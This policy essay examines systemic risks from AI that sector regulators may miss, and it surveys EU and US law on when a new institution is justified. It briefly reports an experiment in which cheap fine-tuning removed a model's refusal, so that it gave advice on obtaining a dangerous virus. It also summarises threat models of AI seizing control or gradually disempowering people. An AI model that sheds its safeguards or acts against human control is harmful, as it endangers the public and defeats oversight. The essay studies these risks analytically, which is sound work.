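# Systemic risks from AI that existing regulators may miss, and when a new institution is justified

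## What systemic risk means and how regulators get their remits

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads through a whole system, or strikes all of it at once, instead of staying with one firm or person. The system can be finance, health care or public information. Economists developed the idea for banks. European Union law now also applies it to artificial intelligence, especially to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their own products.

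The law gives most regulators a remit narrower than a whole system, limited to particular subjects, actors and harms. A medicines agency oversees medicines, for example, and a bank supervisor oversees banks. Some risks from AI fit badly into this arrangement. Hundreds of firms in unrelated sectors may depend on one model, and a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) may cause harm before it has sold anything. If no existing regulator can deal with such a risk, a government has to choose between widening an existing mandate and creating a new institution. That choice depends on what existing regulators lack and on the meaning of "systemic", which differs between laws.

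### From bank runs to AI models

The classic example of systemic risk is a bank run. A bank lends out most of its depositors' money, so it cannot repay all of them on the same day. If enough depositors panic and try to withdraw their money, even a sound bank can fail, and the panic may spread to other banks.

One of the most cited definitions of systemic risk, from *What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003), is "the risk or probability of breakdowns in an entire system", which shows up as most or all of the parts moving together. Kaufman and Scott found the term used for three ideas. The first is a big shock, a single large event that hurts most of the economy at nearly the same time. The second is a chain reaction, in which Bank A defaults on what it owes Bank B, the loss is larger than B's capital, B then defaults on Bank C, and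 so on, although only A was exposed to the original shock. The third is a common shock, which can spread without debts between banks. When one bank fails, investors cannot quickly tell which others hold similar assets, so they pull their money out of everything that looks similar until they can tell which are sound.

Kaufman and Scott doubted that chain reactions do much damage in practice. When Continental Illinois failed in 1984, it was the seventh biggest bank in the United States, and nearly 2,300 other banks had money in it. The federal deposit insurer covered every creditor, but congressional staff estimated what would have happened if it hadn't. They found that 27 other banks would have become insolvent if creditors had lost sixty cents on the dollar, far more than the actual loss, and that none would have if creditors had lost ten cents. Kaufman and Scott concluded that trouble at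 one bank did affect others, but almost only those with similar investments.

They were writing five years before the 2008 financial crisis, and mostly about American banks, so their calm about contagion deserves some caution. The point about similar investments is more useful for AI. Two hospitals that have no dealings with each other can still go wrong at the same time if both bought software that runs on the same model. This is called correlated failure, which means that several systems go wrong at the same time for a shared reason, such as a common model, supplier or training data.

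The definition is vague about what counts as a "breakdown". The Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* calls it probably the best published definition, but asks whether anyone could tell with any precision that the run on Northern Rock, a British bank, risked a breakdown of the financial system. The economist John Taylor pointed out in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* that a clear definition would limit government bailouts, since a failure that did not meet it would give no grounds for a rescue. Definitions limit regulators in much the same way, because their power to step in often depends on whether an event fits a defined term.

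After the 2008 crisis, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) created the European Systemic Risk Board. It defined systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could do serious harm to the EU's internal market and the real economy. Disruption is a lower threshold than breakdown. In 2019 the European Union reworded the definition so that serious harm to the economy of a single member state is enough to meet the real-economy part of the test. The original preamble also names three signs that an institution matters to the whole system: its size, how tightly it connects to others, and whether anyone else could supply the same service if it failed. One could assess an AI supplier on all three.

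The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the term "systemic risk" in a different sense. Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", from the model into the products that companies build on it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) revised the Act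 but left this definition unchanged.

The two definitions differ on where systemic risk comes from. In finance, any intermediary, market or piece of infrastructure may be systemically important, and much depends on how they connect. Under the AI Act, the risk must come from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The AI Act covers a wider range of harms, since damage to health or rights can count without a financial crash, but it still requires a link to the market. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lists four groups of systemic risk that very large platforms must assess, including illegal content and effects on elections, but does not define the term.

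Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the AI Act is wrong to tie systemic risk to the most advanced models. Their clearest example is hallucination, the confident output of false information. Newer models tend to make fewer factual errors than older ones, so the risk is not obviously "specific" to the most advanced models, and it may fall outside the Act's definition even if millions of people believe the errors. The three authors accept that a strong model's mistakes could be more convincing, but they are not confident that this would bring hallucination back within the definition.

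They read "specific" as a matter of degree. On this reading, help with building a biological weapon counts if the newest models give an attacker significantly more of it than older models did. A danger that is high but equal in old and new models would not count. Hacker and colleagues accept that there are good reasons to regulate only the largest models, such as having a clear line and sparing small firms. But they object to writing that choice into the definition of systemic risk, as if smaller models could not cause it. Their objection seems right, at least for anyone looking for risks that regulators miss, because a definition tied to the most advanced models would exclude some of those risks from the start.

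### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker and colleagues proposed their own framework at FAccT 2026, a computing conference on fairness and accountability. They draw four criteria from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. The first is scale, or how much of a system the harm reaches. The second is collective harm, which is damage beyond the sum of the individual injuries, as when people stop trusting sources of information in general, including evidence in court. The third is irreversibility. An apology or a model update, for example, does not undo years of exclusion from jobs or credit. The fourth is complexity, which means that the parts of a system interact, so a small fault can cascade in ways nobody can fully predict.

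They also sort systemic risks by the level at which the risks arise. Some come from a single model that many users depend on. If a leading language model is biased against some group, that bias affects hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. Other risks come from several models that fail together because they are similar. For example, trading programs that learned from similar data may all sell at the same time when the market falls, which deepens the fall.

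A third level pairs a model with a platform, where a social network spreads the model's output to many more people. The paper's example is Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's network X, which produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent. The last level pairs a model with an institution. Police forecasting software that learned from biased records can keep sending officers and money to the same districts, making the old pattern routine.

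The framework works well for sorting risks, and its levels give some indication of which regulators would have to talk to each other. It is less useful for deciding which risks are systemic, because none of its criteria has a threshold. The paper applies it to large-scale discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage, and classifies all three as systemic. The framework does exclude isolated cases. ChatGPT once falsely connected a Norwegian man to child murder, which harmed him gravely but is not a systemic risk if such errors stay exceptional.

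### What the literature counts as systemic

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) gives a wider inventory of 13 categories of risk and 50 sources (causes or contributing factors). It draws on 86 documents found by searching three academic databases. Three researchers separately screened 1,452 unique results by title and abstract, then checked 112 more closely to select the 86.

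| Category | What the literature discusses |
|---|---|
| Control | AI acting against human interests, including loss of control |
| Democracy | Erosion of democratic processes and of trust in institutions |
| Discrimination | Inequality and bias on a large scale |
| Economy | Upheaval in labour markets, wealth inequality, financial instability |
| Environment | Climate change and pollution |
| Fundamental rights | Large-scale violation of rights and freedoms |
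| Governance | Failures of regulation and oversight as AI changes |
| Harms to non-humans | Harm to animals; AI that can suffer |
| Information | Large-scale influence on communication and knowledge |
| Irreversible change | Lasting damage to social structures, norms and relationships |
| Power | Concentration of military, economic or political power |
| Security | Cyber warfare, arms races, geopolitical instability |
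| Warfare | AI amplifying the effects or failures of nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons |

The taxonomy records what scholars write about. Uuk and colleagues say they do not judge how plausible the risks are, and they list the categories alphabetically. A risk's inclusion is therefore not evidence that it is likely or that regulators have missed it. The review is also a first version, based on a quick reading of the 86 documents, many of which had not been peer reviewed.

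Uuk and colleagues adopt the AI Act's definition, which they note differs from usage in finance. The financial idea appears mostly in their list of sources of risk, which includes "algorithmic monoculture" (the dominance of a few models), dependence on particular providers, and connections between networks that let a fault spread. They also observe that these harms usually build up gradually, more like climate change than a crash. If that is right, a regulator that waits for a dramatic event may act too late.

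### Remit, powers and budget

A regulator can do only what the law allows. The statute that creates it, or a later one that gives it a new task, sets its remit and lists its powers, such as demanding documents, inspecting premises, imposing fines or taking a product off the market. Its money usually comes from the legislature's budget or from fees on the firms it supervises. A regulator can be strong in one of remit, powers and funding but weak in the other two.

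The European Systemic Risk Board, for example, has a very wide remit but weak powers. It covers the whole EU financial system, and its field is macroprudential regulation, which aims at the stability of that system rather than the soundness of each firm. It can collect information, normally in a form that hides the identity of individual firms, and issue warnings and recommendations to governments and supervisors. Those who receive a recommendation must act on it or justify their inaction. The board cannot give orders to banks. It also has no legal personality, and the European Central Bank provides its analytical and administrative support.

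Regulators can fall short at each of these points, and each shortfall needs its own name. A mandate gap exists when no regulator's remit covers the risk. It is the hardest shortfall to prove, because someone has to check every statute that might apply and find that none does. A slow decline of public trust in written information would be a mandate gap if no law made anyone responsible for it.

A power gap exists when a regulator has a risk in its remit but cannot compel the actor who causes it, or when the event falls outside a legal definition or threshold. The AI Act has such a gap. Its current text, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The European Commission oversees general-purpose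 models under the Act, but a laboratory accident during training seems to fall outside it. It is less clear how far the exclusion applies when a developer uses an unreleased model inside the company, because the Act also treats supply "for own use" as putting a system into service.

A regulator has a capacity gap when it has the remit and the powers but lacks the staff, information or access to use them. Powers under the EU's AI Act do little until there are authorities to use them, and the European Union conceded in the preamble to the Digital Omnibus that the Act's governance framework had come late at national level.

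The aggregation gap is the one closest to systemic risk. Each regulator finds the risk in its own area acceptable, but nobody is responsible for assessing the combined risk. European finance was in this position before 2010, when authorities at different levels each did some of the system-wide analysis, but no mechanism ensured that anyone identified systemic risks and acted on them.

### Possible responses, from light to heavy

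The gaps call for different remedies, since more staff can close a capacity gap but can't supply a missing mandate. Governments have roughly seven options, listed below in loose order because a government can often set up a coordinating committee without legislation, while amending a mandate usually needs a vote.

1. Use existing authorities, the powers that current statutes already give to government bodies, whether or not anyone wrote them with AI in mind. A regulator can issue guidance or open a case without waiting for parliament.
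2. Amend a mandate. The Digital Omnibus did this in July 2026, when, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office.
3. Coordinate. A coordinating body brings regulators together and looks for gaps, with few or no powers over companies. The European Systemic Risk Board is an elaborate one, with central bank governors and the heads of three EU supervisory authorities among its voting members.
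4. Add a unit to an existing body. The AI Office, despite its name, is legally a function of the European Commission and has no separate existence.
5. Set up a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry funds and partly runs, and which sets and enforces rules under a public regulator's supervision. American stockbrokers have long worked under one.
6. Create an agency. The strongest form is an independent agency, whose heads the government of the day cannot dismiss at will. In the United States this has become much harder to build. As NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported, the court ruled 6–3 that President Trump had lawfully dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, and it overturned a precedent from 1935. Congress could still create an AI agency with its own staff and expertise, but it may not be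 able to protect the people at the top.
7. Create an international body. States do this by treaty or agreement, and the body gets only the access to which they consent. The usual comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear material.

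## How a risk can fall between regulators

Regulators can all miss the same risk even if each of them is competent, honest and well funded. Legal scholars and economists have described several ways this can happen, many of them before anyone worried about AI models. Their theories can show that a gap is possible, but whether a particular gap exists depends on what the statutes say, and whether it matters depends on how often the harm occurs and how bad it is.

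### Remits that do not meet

A legislature that divides a subject between regulators may leave part of it uncovered. In *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, Gersen (2014) imagines Congress dividing a policy area between two agencies. Congress can make their powers exclusive or shared, and can have them together cover all of the area or only part of it, which gives four possible arrangements.

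| | The agencies cover the whole area | Part of the area goes to neither agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Exclusive powers** | No overlap, no gap | No overlap, but a gap |
| **Shared powers** | Overlap, no gap | Overlap and a gap |

The last arrangement is especially relevant to AI. A company can be right to complain that several regulators are asking it about the same product, even though no regulator is responsible for some other risk from that product.

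In *Designing Agencies*, Gersen (2011) calls a gap between regulators' jurisdictions "jurisdictional underlap", an idea he developed in a 2006 article. He says scholars have paid it much less attention than overlap. The boundaries of the gap are usually unclear. Congress may even want them unclear, because agencies that hope to gain jurisdiction then have a reason to build expertise and claim the area.

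This only works if agencies want more jurisdiction, and often they don't. For many years the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) maintained that it had no power to regulate tobacco. When it eventually claimed that power, the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not granted it. The Environmental Protection Agency later said it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases, but the court ruled in 2007 that they did fall under the Clean Air Act. So an agency's own statement that a risk lies outside its remit is fairly weak evidence of a mandate gap.

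Overlap doesn't guarantee that anyone acts, either. Since the financial reforms of 2010, the American securities and derivatives regulators have been able to enforce each other's rules in some areas. But enforcement is expensive, and Gersen points out that each agency may prefer to let the other pay for it. A single agency would act whenever it thought the case worth the cost, but when two agencies share the power, both may wait. In a model by the political scientist Michael Ting, which Gersen summarises, this free-riding does the most damage when the agencies want roughly what the legislature wants.

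Exclusive remits may also let firms choose their regulator. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2019) argues that American financial institutions could place themselves under the weakest supervisor, and that more overlap might have prevented this. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) argues that lawmakers keep giving agencies fragmented and overlapping powers, and that merging agencies will not solve the resulting problems.

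### Goals that are hard to measure

A regulator can give little attention to a risk that is clearly within its remit. Nearly every agency has several goals, and some of them conflict. The FDA has to keep unsafe drugs off the market and get good drugs to patients quickly. The Federal Aviation Administration has to promote air travel and keep it safe.

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, uses the economics of delegation to predict that agencies will neglect goals that are hard to measure and conflict with easily measured ones. A legislature can't watch everything an agency does, so it rewards or punishes the agency according to the results it can see. Effort spent on a goal that is hard to measure therefore earns the agency little credit. If that effort also makes a measurable goal harder to reach, the agency loses credit.

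The distortion can arise without industry influence or laziness. It can arise even if the agency's staff want exactly what the legislature wants, as long as the legislature isn't sure of that and therefore relies on measured results.

Biber's main case is the US Forest Service. In 1960 Congress told it to manage the national forests for recreation, grazing, timber, water, wildlife and fish. Timber is easy to count, and the service judged its field staff partly by timber quotas. Most of its professionals had trained as foresters at a time when forestry meant growing wood. The service took years to shift towards the other goals, partly because it was slow to collect information about them.

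Biber discusses other explanations for the same history. Members of Congress pressed the service to keep cutting, and timber sales paid for part of its budget, so the service may have been doing what Congress really wanted. He accepts that if a legislature is content with the neglect, there may be no problem to solve. The case illustrates the theory but doesn't clearly rule out these alternatives.

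Preventing correlated failure seems like the kind of goal that Biber's theory predicts agencies will neglect. A bank supervisor can measure a bank's capital every quarter, but it is much harder to measure the risk that many banks will make the same mistake because their software runs on the same model. And if the supervisor pushed banks towards different models, some would have to give up the cheapest or most accurate one, which would count against the supervisor on its more visible goals.

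### Costs and causes outside the sector

Some harms, which economists call externalities, fall on people whom the regulator has no duty to protect. In fraud, for example, AI lets scammers hold convincing conversations with many more potential victims. A bank regulator can count the money stolen from accounts. But the legal scholars Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, are more concerned with how everyone else reacts once they can no longer trust a voice on the phone or a face on a video call. People may become warier of strangers and find it harder to prove who they are, and neither effect appears in a bank's accounts.

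Legislatures can address harms outside an agency's main job by giving every agency a duty to consider them. The US National Environmental Policy Act, for example, requires all federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. By Biber's reasoning, though, agencies may neglect this duty as they do other secondary goals.

The cause of a harm can also lie outside the regulator's sector. Suppose a lender's software runs on a general-purpose model that has a fault. The lending regulator can order the lender to stop using the software or to test it better. But it may have no power to make the developer repair the model, or even to find out how the developer trained it, which would be a power gap. If the same fault affects hospitals and employers, the evidence is scattered too, because each regulator receives a few complaints about its own firms and none has an obvious reason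 to compare them.

Financial regulation shows that this can happen even to a body with a wide remit. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee made up mainly of the heads of financial regulators, to look for threats to the whole US financial system. As Gersen describes it, the council's task includes threats that arise outside financial markets. The council can also place a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision, by a two-thirds vote that includes its chair, the Treasury Secretary. But if every bank depended on an AI developer that wasn't a financial company, the council could identify the developer as a threat and still be unable to place it under supervision. Some other statute might still reach the developer, so the theory can't settle whether the risk falls between regulators.

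Control can also pass in the other direction, from the developer to its users. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about $200 on extra training for a model that had cost Meta an estimated $5 million. The original model refused to explain how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, but the altered one gave step-by-step advice. Rules that apply only to the original developer would not cover whoever makes such a change, and a sector regulator would have no particular reason to look for it.

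### Ten lenders

To illustrate the aggregation gap, suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 5% of sound applicants (people who would repay), and every applicant tries all ten. If the lenders' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given sound applicant is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

Now suppose the lenders use software that runs on the same model. With probability *s* they all make one shared decision about an applicant, and otherwise each decides independently. The chance that all ten wrongly reject a sound applicant is then

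*s* × 0.05 + (1 − *s*) × 0.05¹⁰

The second part is so small that the result is almost exactly 5% of *s*. If *s* is 0.6, about 3% of sound applicants cannot get a loan anywhere. Each lender's own error rate is *s* × 0.05 + (1 − *s*) × 0.05, which is 5% for any *s*. The figures for a million sound applicants are as follows.

| Chance of a shared decision (*s*) | Rejected by any one lender | Rejected by at least one of the ten | Rejected by all ten |
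|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | about 401,000 | practically none |
| 0.1 | 50,000 | about 366,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.6 | 50,000 | about 191,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The ten lenders make a total of 500,000 wrongful rejections in every row, but sharing a model concentrates them on fewer people. Complaints could therefore mislead a regulator who relied on them, because fewer people have a wrongful rejection to complain about even as more are rejected by all ten lenders.

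A supervisor who checks the lenders one at a time finds a 5% error rate at each one. The result is the same whether one supervisor checks all ten lenders or ten supervisors check one each, so a single regulator responsible for all ten could still have an aggregation gap. To find the problem, someone has to track the same applicants across lenders.

Better software doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Suppose the new model cuts every lender's error rate from 5% to 1%, but the lenders now share 60% of their decisions where they used to share none. Then 0.6% of sound applicants, or 6,000 in a million, would be rejected by every lender, compared with almost none before.

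The example exaggerates the contrast because lenders' errors were never independent. Human loan officers also read the same credit records and learned similar rules of thumb. The true starting point is therefore well above 1 in 10 trillion, and the harm from sharing a model is the increase over that higher figure. Many applicants would also give up long before the tenth lender. The arithmetic shows that firm-by-firm checks can miss a large change, but the size of *s* in real markets has to be measured, ideally through experiments on how often different models make the same mistakes.

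Engineers give an aircraft more than one engine so that it can keep flying if one fails, and Gersen applies the same principle to government. A second agency reduces the chance of failure most when its errors are unrelated to the first agency's. If two regulators rely on the same test of the same model, the second may add little protection.

### Change without a triggering event

Two accounts of AI risk try to explain how harm could build up for years before any dramatic event, or without one.

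*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. On the "decisive" route, one abrupt event causes the catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs, weaken society until it can no longer absorb a shock. A triggering event then causes an irreversible collapse.

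Kasirzadeh's accumulative route therefore ends in an event, but the event may be a modest one that a healthier society would have survived. Someone who investigated only the trigger would miss most of the cause. Before the event, each disruption may be tolerable on its own and fall to a different regulator. She argues that critical thresholds exist but leaves open how to locate them, so a regulator who accepted her argument would still not know when to step in.

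*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a process that needs no triggering event. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers, and firms need workers and customers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and wages have made up about 60% of national income for more than a century. If AI can do nearly all work more cheaply than people, institutions will depend on people less and face less pressure to give them what they want.

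Competition drives the process, because a firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to one that doesn't. Changes in one area also spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politics, and a state that depends on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues add that employing people brings social security contributions and minimum wages, while using AI brings few comparable costs. They say AI operates in a "regulatory vacuum", which was an overstatement even then, because the European Union had already passed its AI Act.

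In the milder version of the scenario, people stay rich while they lose influence. They live on investments or government payments, and output grows quickly. This is difficult for regulators because the usual indicators would look good. A financial supervisor would see profitable firms and a competition authority might see falling prices, so no agency would have a reason to object.

These arguments are about the future, and they depend on AI replacing human labour almost everywhere and on governments failing to respond, possibly for a long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, points out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues also concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, so their argument gives regulators little guidance on what to do.

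Gradual loss of control may not be a job for a regulator. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats it as a risk with no single responsible agent and no defining event, and concludes that much of the work would lie in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Those are mostly questions of tax, welfare and employment, which parliaments and finance ministries normally decide. A body that tracked how small changes add up could warn them, but it could hardly set tax policy itself.

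### Regulating the technology or its uses

One response to risks that sector regulators can miss is to regulate AI as a technology, as Arbel and colleagues propose. Their "systemic" regulation would cover the design, training and testing of AI systems as well as their uses, and might require approval before release. They wrote when GPT-4 was the most advanced language model, but their four reasons for it don't depend on any particular model.

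1. Many risks are inherent in the technology and arise wherever people use it. A system that can infer private facts from harmless data threatens privacy in every sector.
2. Separate laws for each harm would be slow and costly to pass, and would probably leave gaps between them.
3. Developers cannot ensure that people use a general-purpose system as intended. Copies are cheap and leave little trace, so regulators cannot follow every use.
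4. New harms will appear that nobody has predicted, and a law written for a known harm will not cover them.

The opposing view is that governments should regulate the uses of AI, not the underlying technology. An IBM representative urged the US Senate to take this approach in 2023, and Arbel and colleagues call it "a grave mistake". IBM had an obvious commercial interest, but there is a serious argument for its position. Most harm to a person, such as a refused loan or a wrong diagnosis, occurs in a particular use. Hacker and colleagues report a similar criticism of the AI Act, which is that it focuses on models even though many harms appear only in the application.

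Sector regulators may also know more about those uses. *Antitrust Enforcement and Sectoral Regulation* compares the US Federal Communications Commission, which repeatedly deals with the same communications companies, with the competition agencies, which cover the whole economy and meet most firms only occasionally. Repeated contact should give a regulator a better understanding of an industry. The drawback is that large communications companies invest heavily in lobbying the commission, and politics matters more there than at the competition agencies.

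Arbel and colleagues' example of an inherent risk somewhat supports their opponents. They write that sorting people on the basis of historical data inherently leads to discrimination. They may be right, but a lending regulator can test whether a given lender discriminates, and by how much, without knowing much about how the developer trained the model. Their third and fourth reasons are stronger, because knowing about lending doesn't help with a use that no sector regulator covers or a harm that nobody has thought of.

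The two sides are closer than their slogans make them sound. Arbel and colleagues accept that rules for particular uses are needed too, and the example of the ten lenders shows why. A lending regulator can recognize a wrongful rejection and obtain the records, but it may not know that ten differently branded products run on one model. A regulator of AI developers could know about the shared model without knowing who was refused a loan.

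## What US law already reaches

Four American studies have done part of the statute-by-statute checking needed to prove a mandate gap. Three looked mostly at how particular industries use AI and found that existing law already covers a lot. The fourth looked at the companies that build the most advanced models and concluded that existing law could not support a full system for overseeing them.

### Fifty gaps in the literature

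Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a researcher on AI governance, made the most systematic count of "regulatory gaps" in the United States, which are cases where the law fails to deal with something a technology has brought about. He searched four academic databases, found 5,240 candidate articles and kept 241, published between 1976 and February 2018. They described 50 existing or future gaps. His Brookings summary, *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*, sorts them into four types.

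| Type | Share of the 50 | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 12% | AI creates behaviour that needs its own government response | The FDA cannot easily run a standard trial on diagnostic software that keeps learning from patients |
| Obsolescence | 20% | AI makes a rule irrelevant or unenforceable | California's insurance discount for safe drivers means little if the car does the driving |
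| Targeting | 26% | A rule covers AI that it shouldn't, or misses AI that it should cover | Colorado's drunk-driving law may apply to someone riding home in a fully autonomous car |
| Uncertainty | 42% | It is unclear how to classify the technology | Officials and scholars disagree about whether the US already has autonomous weapons |

Gutierrez concluded that few if any of the gaps require an overhaul of government. Adapting existing policies could probably close even the six novel ones.

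This is some evidence against creating a new agency, but it is limited because the 12% does not estimate the share of AI risks that have no regulator. The review counts what scholars had written about, and it gives a car insurance discount the same weight as autonomous weapons. It also stops in early 2018, before general-purpose models were in wide use. And the four types describe how well a rule fits a technology, not whether a regulator exists. In Gutierrez's example, the FDA lacked a suitable test for medical software, which is clearly in its remit. That is closer to a capacity gap.

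### Unused powers in sector agencies

In June 2024 two left-leaning policy groups, the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact, published *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues, 2024). The report surveys powers that the White House, the Labor and Education departments, the housing regulators and nine financial bodies could already use, and makes more than 80 recommendations that would not need a new law. In Tech Policy Press' *A roadmap for regulating high-risk AI under existing US law*, the two groups called these powers "untapped".

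The number shows that agencies have legal arguments available, but not that those arguments would win. Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues picked the powers that best matched a practical recommendation and did not analyse the risk of losing in court. They still wanted Congress to pass AI legislation.

The survey by Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues also found a more basic problem: the federal government has no complete list of its own powers over AI. President Trump ordered agencies to review those powers in 2019, and the White House budget office told them in 2020 to identify the relevant statutes. They report that only the Department of Health and Human Services seems to have answered in detail. The department found that many statutes could apply to AI without mentioning it, including laws on civil rights and education. Other departments might well find the same if they looked, so any claim of a mandate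 gap in US law rests on an incomplete list of existing powers.

Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied one sector more closely in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*. They narrowed their focus from transport to commercial aviation and chose two uses of AI, in air traffic control and in systems on board aircraft. They then identified the responsible offices at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and compared the rules those offices enforce with what the AI might do.

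Corrigan and colleagues found that the FAA's powers generally cover both uses, but its rules on software, testing, pilot licensing, training, cybersecurity and data need updating. The agency also needs more people who understand AI, and there are no good, agreed tests of whether an AI system is safe. These are mostly capacity gaps, and Corrigan and colleagues expect other agencies to lack AI expertise and agreed safety tests too.

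There are two arguments for relying on existing agencies, at least in the near term. A new AI agency would probably take years to fund and staff, and it should be easier to teach aviation experts about AI than to teach AI experts about every industry that uses it. Both points are reasonable, but aviation is close to the best case for relying on an existing agency. A single agency has dealt with automation in aviation for decades, and it has to certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it.

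The method is also unlikely to reveal a risk that belongs to no sector, because it begins with a sector. Corrigan and colleagues acknowledge that some chatbots may not fall neatly under any agency, and they do not rule out new powers over general-purpose systems.

### Could existing law license frontier models?

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo from July 2024, starts with the technology. It describes a system of oversight in which the government would do three things:

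1. track and license the hardware used to make frontier models;
2. track and license the creation of those models;
3. license their dissemination, meaning their release or transfer to others.

The memo then goes through the laws that might support such a system, from most to least promising. The institute concludes that a full system would almost certainly need new legislation. It deliberately considered even far-fetched options, which makes this conclusion more convincing. Several of these legal authorities have changed since 2024, however.

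Congress passed the **Defense Production Act** in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industry for national defence. Congress has since widened the act's definition of "national defense" to cover many other emergencies. In 2023 President Biden used the act to make developers report on the training, security and safety testing of their most powerful models. The institute thought the public objections were legally weak but noted that the government had mostly used the same power for one-off surveys of an industry. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement but left the underlying power in place.

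That power is temporary. The act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress revived it and has since extended it for short periods. The latest extension, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), runs only to December 11, 2026. A few provisions have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. One lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and protects the participants from antitrust suits. If the rest of the act lapsed, the government could still approve a joint safety pause by the leading labs, but it would lose the act's power to demand information from them.

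The act also lets the president allocate scarce materials and facilities. In theory, he could reserve AI chips for companies that meet safety conditions. But no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and even during the COVID-19 pandemic the government used the act to increase production of masks and vaccines, not to withhold supplies. In 2026 it was used in a similar way for munitions (The National, *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies*, 2026) and a gas pipeline (Roll Call, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026). The act also came up that February in a Pentagon ultimatum to Anthropic, when the government wanted fewer limits on military use of the company's models (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, Associated Press, 2026).

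**Export controls.** The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require a licence to export goods, software or data with military uses. "Export" can include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States, which matters for AI developers because they employ many foreign researchers. The bureau can also act at once by sending a company an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation a new rule normally needs.

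As of 2024, the government had used these controls mainly on chips, and the institute's memo treated their use on models as a possibility. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a rule covering the weights (the learned numbers a model runs on) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped it that May. In June 2026 the bureau sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to share one of its models, according to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, noted that the memo had mentioned this possibility, but complained that the public had no warning and learned of the decision from Anthropic.

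Export controls have two main limits. They generally don't apply to software that anyone can download, so they do little about openly published models. They may also conflict with the First Amendment, since courts in the 1990s struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. The institute thinks the government would have a better case with model weights, because people can't read them the way they read source code.

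**Emergency economic powers.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions with foreigners after he declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. He might use this power to require American labs to pass a safety evaluation before selling to foreign customers. But the act doesn't cover purely domestic sales. It also exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights count. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests the justices will not accept every broad reading of it.

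**Funding conditions.** Courts have usually let the president attach conditions to federal contracts if the conditions are reasonably related to efficient purchasing. A contract could forbid a company from releasing an advanced model before experts review it. President Trump used this power in July 2025, when he told agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of accuracy and ideological neutrality. A company can avoid such conditions by turning down federal money.

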